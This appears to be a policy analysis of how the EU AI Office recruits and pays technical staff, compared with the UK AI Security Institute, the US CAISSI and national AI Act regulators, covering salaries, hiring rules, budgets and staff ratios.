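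The same objection would apply at the AI Office, whose first inquiries concern two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. A junior engineer would attract much less attention than a chief economist, so exceptions may be easier to defend for junior posts. But the 2026 call lists citizenship as a condition and mentions no exceptions.

Special pay for engineers would be much harder to arrange, because the pay scale is part of EU law. The Commission would have to propose a change, and the Parliament and the member states would have to agree. The last two revisions of the staff rules, in 2004 and 2014, both aimed to save money on salaries and pensions, according to the European Court of Auditors. There is little sign of another. The staff union Renouveau & Démocratie (2025) reported that a Commission official had given oral but not written assurances that there would be no further reform.

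The European Commission says it is reviewing its whole organisation and that final recommendations are due by the end of 2026. An outside group that advised on the review published its report in October. According to Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission’s civil service as a case of institutional adaptation*, the group worked within the existing staff rules and recommended improving the mix of permanent and temporary staff.

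Temporary agents also have fixed-term jobs, but they are paid on the higher scale for officials. Under the European Commission's 2025 notice for the compliance unit, a recruit in a field with no recent or planned competition normally starts at grade AD5, where basic pay is €6,153 a month. Managers can raise that to AD6 or AD7 for reasons that include "labour market conditions", and to AD8 in very exceptional circumstances. At AD8 the engineer in the example would get €8,911, or 77% more than as a contract agent.

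This would be far below a seven-figure package, but it might compete with pay at an ordinary European technology company. But officials and people who have passed an EU competition have priority for these posts, and a temporary contract can last at most five years. The post in the notice was for a legal team leader, so the Office already uses these better terms for lawyers. More temporary posts would raise the share of engineers only if the Office gave most of them to engineers.

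In September 2026 the EU institutions opened a competition at AD8 for experts in AI and cybersecurity, with a deadline of 13 October, according to the Dutch foreign ministry's notice *ICT selectieprocedure (AD8) voor AI en cybersecurity experts bij de EU* (2026). The competition should produce a list of people whom the Office can hire on better terms than those of the July call. Because temporary agents take the grade of a recent competition in their field, AD8 might also become the normal starting grade for AI experts rather than a rare exception, although the Commission may interpret the rule more narrowly. Candidates have to sit reasoning tests, a test of specialist knowledge and a written test, so this route is unlikely to be quick.

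The auditors would probably approve of this approach, since they mainly found that the staff rules are flexible and the institutions don't make full use of them. The European Commission (2024) agreed and accepted all their recommendations. But the auditors also warned that departments that rely on temporary staff may struggle to keep their work going when people leave. That risk is serious for an office whose cases may last for years. An engineer who tests a model in 2027 may have left by the time the company challenges the result in court.

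Secondment, where another employer lends an expert for a fixed period, avoids the pay scale because the home employer normally keeps paying the salary. In 2026 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, whose digital unit consists of experts in law, social sciences and statistics, sought an AI specialist for a one-year secondment. It had to extend the deadline (*Seconded National Expert*, 2026). The lenders are usually national governments, and those that have AI engineers need them for their own duties under the AI Act. AI companies have many more engineers, but someone on a company's payroll could hardly investigate that company or its competitors.

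## The UK AI Security Institute and other public bodies compared

Britain competes with the Commission for many of the same engineers and has hired more of them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests advanced models, often before their release, and advises ministers, but it has no power to enforce rules. DSIT (2026) reported in its accounts for the year to March 2026 that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models.

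### How AISI hired its engineers

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chairs AISI, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy, so that it could work like "great startups within government". British government departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition. The institute's freedom in hiring was based on a law that lets a regulator, the Civil Service Commission, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them.

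AISI asked for such exceptions in 2024. The people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission tried out "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition if the type of job and the selection process met agreed conditions. It monitored the results, then raised the number of exceptions the department could use, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

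The regulator was describing its own success and didn't say how many people AISI hired this way or how long each hire took. It also described exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", so AISI may face the same problem as the AI Office when contracts run out.

The selection process also differs from the EU's. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a take-home coding exercise, and have two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. A coding exercise is probably a better test of whether somebody can build a model evaluation than the multiple-choice tests the EU requires.

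AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor visas, but its policy and operations staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules. Security vetting narrows the pool of technical candidates somewhat, because the two more common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but a researcher who has just moved to the UK couldn't do all of the institute's work.

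AISI also made experience at leading AI companies one of its main measures of success. Petropoulos and Reddel reported that within three months of its founding it had hired people with more than 50 years of such experience combined. That could be ten people with five years each, but most governments had nobody with that background. The early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Leung became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving is no longer its chief scientist.

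### Pay and budget

In August 2026 AISI advertised technical salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, depending on level. Its *Expression of Interest* notice splits each salary into a base and a "technical allowance". At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base of £74,605. This lets AISI pay engineers more while keeping base salaries modest. The EU AI Office's contract agents get no allowance for scarce skills, though EU staff do get allowances for having children or moving abroad.

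The Portuguese engineer with eight years' experience, who would earn about €70,000 a year before deductions at the AI Office, could also apply to AISI. AISI's lowest salary is about €74,000 at the exchange rates Transformer used in 2025, and she would earn between €97,000 and €108,000 on the second of its five levels. The pay gap would be smaller after tax, because EU tax is lighter than British income tax.

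AISI still pays far less than the companies do. A $1 million package, of the kind Transformer described, is about five times AISI's top salary. But AISI's salaries suggest how much the Commission would have to pay to compete with another public employer. Basic pay at grade AD8, which the Commission can offer some temporary staff, is about €107,000 a year. That is within AISI's range for the second level, so the Office could roughly match AISI's offer to this engineer without a change to the EU's staff rules, if it could justify the grade.

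AISI started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer cited. The British sum was worth about two and a half times as much, but the comparison is rough because the two amounts may cover different periods and the AI Office can also draw on the Commission's other departments.

AISI's budget is now £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. In October the government promised a further £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give the period the money covers.

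High salaries explain only a small part of this spending. If 100 engineers all earned the top salary, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million a year, or a quarter of the budget. AISI also funds outside research and has priority access to government supercomputers. In Brussels, paying 40 engineers an extra €60,000 each would cost €2.4 million a year. The Commission could probably afford that, but its pay scale doesn't allow it.

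AISI offered higher pay, quicker hiring and visas, a London office, access to unreleased models and the freedom to publish research. Because it had all these advantages at once, it is hard to know which mattered most. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI attracted top technical people despite paying less than private companies, which suggests that the work itself was a large part of the appeal. If so, raising salaries in Brussels would help less than the pay gap implies. The Office's new right to demand access to models might help more, if engineers believe they will get to use it.

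### Is AISI five times the size of the AI Office?

In December 2024 Voss wrote that Britain alone had "five times the capacity of the EU for AI oversight". He was comparing AISI's entire staff of 150 with the 30 or so people in the AI Office who were then working on the AI Act. If he had counted everyone in both organisations, the ratio would have been less than two.

Voss had reason to leave out the rest of the Office, because much of it worked on other things, while AISI dealt only with advanced AI. Even the 30 people he counted had to cover the whole Act, not just its rules for advanced models, so in that respect his ratio made the EU look better staffed than it was. But AISI's 150 also included administrators and policy staff, so the ratio doesn't show how many more people Britain had testing models.

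In August 2025 AISI had about 250 staff, of whom about 90 (36%) were technical. In June 2026 the government advertised for a new director to help lead "approximately 200 staff", more than 100 of them technical, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* notice. The technical share had risen to about half.

If both totals are right, the number of non-technical staff fell from 160 to about 100 in ten months. The organisation was growing and announced no such cut in either notice, so the two totals may include different groups, such as contractors or people on loan. The technical figure is more reliable because DSIT's accounts confirm it.

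| What is compared | AISI | AI Office | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AISI staff and those working on the AI Act, December 2024 | 150 | 30 | 5.0 |
| All staff, December 2024 | 150 | 85 | 1.8 |
| All staff, mid-2026 | 200 | 140 | 1.4 |
| All AISI staff and the two enforcement units, mid-2026 | 200 | 71 | 2.8 |
| Technical staff, mid-2026 | 100 | at least 21 | at most about 5 |

The last row is closest to what critics of the Office care about. Its ratio happens to match Voss's, but only if the Office has no more technical staff than Virkkunen's answer implies, which is a bare majority of the safety unit. If the Office has 50 technical staff, AISI has twice as many.

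These figures also bear on the claim that the Office has too many lawyers. Most people in its safety unit, which does the work most similar to AISI's, have technical backgrounds, and about half of AISI's staff are technical. The two therefore seem to have a similar mix of people, although "technical background" may be a looser category than AISI's "technical staff". They differ more clearly in size, since the whole safety unit has about 40 people and AISI has more than 100 technical staff alone.

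### Research and enforcement need different staff

If AISI's testers find a dangerous weakness, they tell the company and the government, and the company decides what to do. AISI doesn't have to prove that a company broke the law, so it needs no one to draft formal demands for documents, run hearings or defend fines in court. An enforcement body whose staff was half engineers might have too few people to do that legal work.

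Even so, about half of AISI's staff aren't technical. They work in policy, operations, delivery and national security, and some of them recruit the engineers or run the institute's computers. If a research body needs that many non-technical staff, the AI Office is likely to have a lower technical share, because it has to run legal cases and also handles research, health and industrial policy. A low technical share across the whole Office is therefore weak evidence that it hired the wrong people.

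Petropoulos and Reddel questioned whether one organisation should promote innovation, study safety and enforce the law, as the Office does, since these aims can conflict. Separating these functions would make the Office's staffing easier to judge, but it wouldn't increase the number of engineers.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute accepted that many AISI staff may work only on advanced models and have no regulatory duties, but he told Transformer it was "hard to understand why the EU AI Office is much less ambitious". His objection has some force, because enforcing a law adds work and is hardly a reason to employ fewer testers.

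AISI's lack of legal power has limited its work. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recounted, but its engineers had no legal means of getting it back sooner. The AI Office could have demanded access and fined a company that refused, but it would have had fewer people to run the tests.

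The Office can make up for part of that shortage by using British tools instead of building all its own. AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running model evaluations, free of charge, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it.

Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the AI Office and at least two people have moved the other way, but these known moves are too few to show a trend. The hiring rules, however, favour Britain, because AISI can offer a technical job to almost anyone who leaves the AI Office, while the Office can normally hire only AISI staff who are EU citizens.

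### The American centre

The United States also began by hiring a well-known researcher. Its AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, recruited Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as head of AI safety within months of its founding. The government has since renamed the institute twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

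In November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026). The government had hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

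Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's managers to report to it informally. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement, so how it affects the centre's findings is unknown. The missing reports are better documented, because members of Congress had been asking about them since August.

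The centre's engineers may still be doing good tests, but if the results stay inside the government, outsiders can't check or learn from them, and any engineer who joined to publish has a reason to leave. The centre has already lost staff, though the report doesn't say how many were technical or why they left.

AISI's leadership has also changed. An interim director was in charge in June 2026, but AISI had filled the post by the end of November, when its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

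The AI Office has some of the American centre's weaknesses. Its safety unit also spent a long time without a permanent head, and the commissioners who decide its cases are politicians. The prospect of a court challenge forces them to give reasons for acting, but they would find it much easier to ignore the Office's engineers if the engineers recommended opening a case.

### National regulators in the EU

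The national authorities that enforce the rest of the AI Act mainly supervise finished AI systems, particularly those the Act classes as high-risk. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that these authorities can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. They therefore need both engineers and lawyers, as the AI Office does, but each is funded by only one country.

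Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss who helped write parts of the Act, doubted in May 2025 that the authorities would get the money. "Most member states are almost broke," he told a conference, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (Riley, 2025). Countries that already struggled to pay for data protection were losing technical staff to companies that could pay far more. He thought the authorities needed "real experts, in order to understand what companies are telling them", and would take at least two to three years to build capacity, which would mean mid-2027 at the earliest.

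Zenner also expected some richer governments to hold back, because they were investing in AI companies and wouldn't want to enforce rules against them. If he is right, more money alone wouldn't solve the problem in those countries.

His account is plausible but contains no staff numbers. The best official sign of delay is that only eight of the 27 countries were on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them. This shows that many governments were late with the paperwork, but a country could be on the list without employing any engineers, or be missing from it despite having a capable regulator. A count of technical staff at even one national authority would be better evidence than Zenner's remarks or the list.

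A country can build its team from an existing regulator. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared three options in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*: a new AI agency, an existing regulator with added duties, and a "competence center" inside an existing regulator. They thought the third was the most promising for Germany. Such a centre would bring lawyers and computer scientists together on particular cases, and could use the experience of banking supervisors, who have tested machine-learning models for years. It would still have to recruit computer scientists, and Novelli and colleagues expected technical posts to be the hardest to fill.
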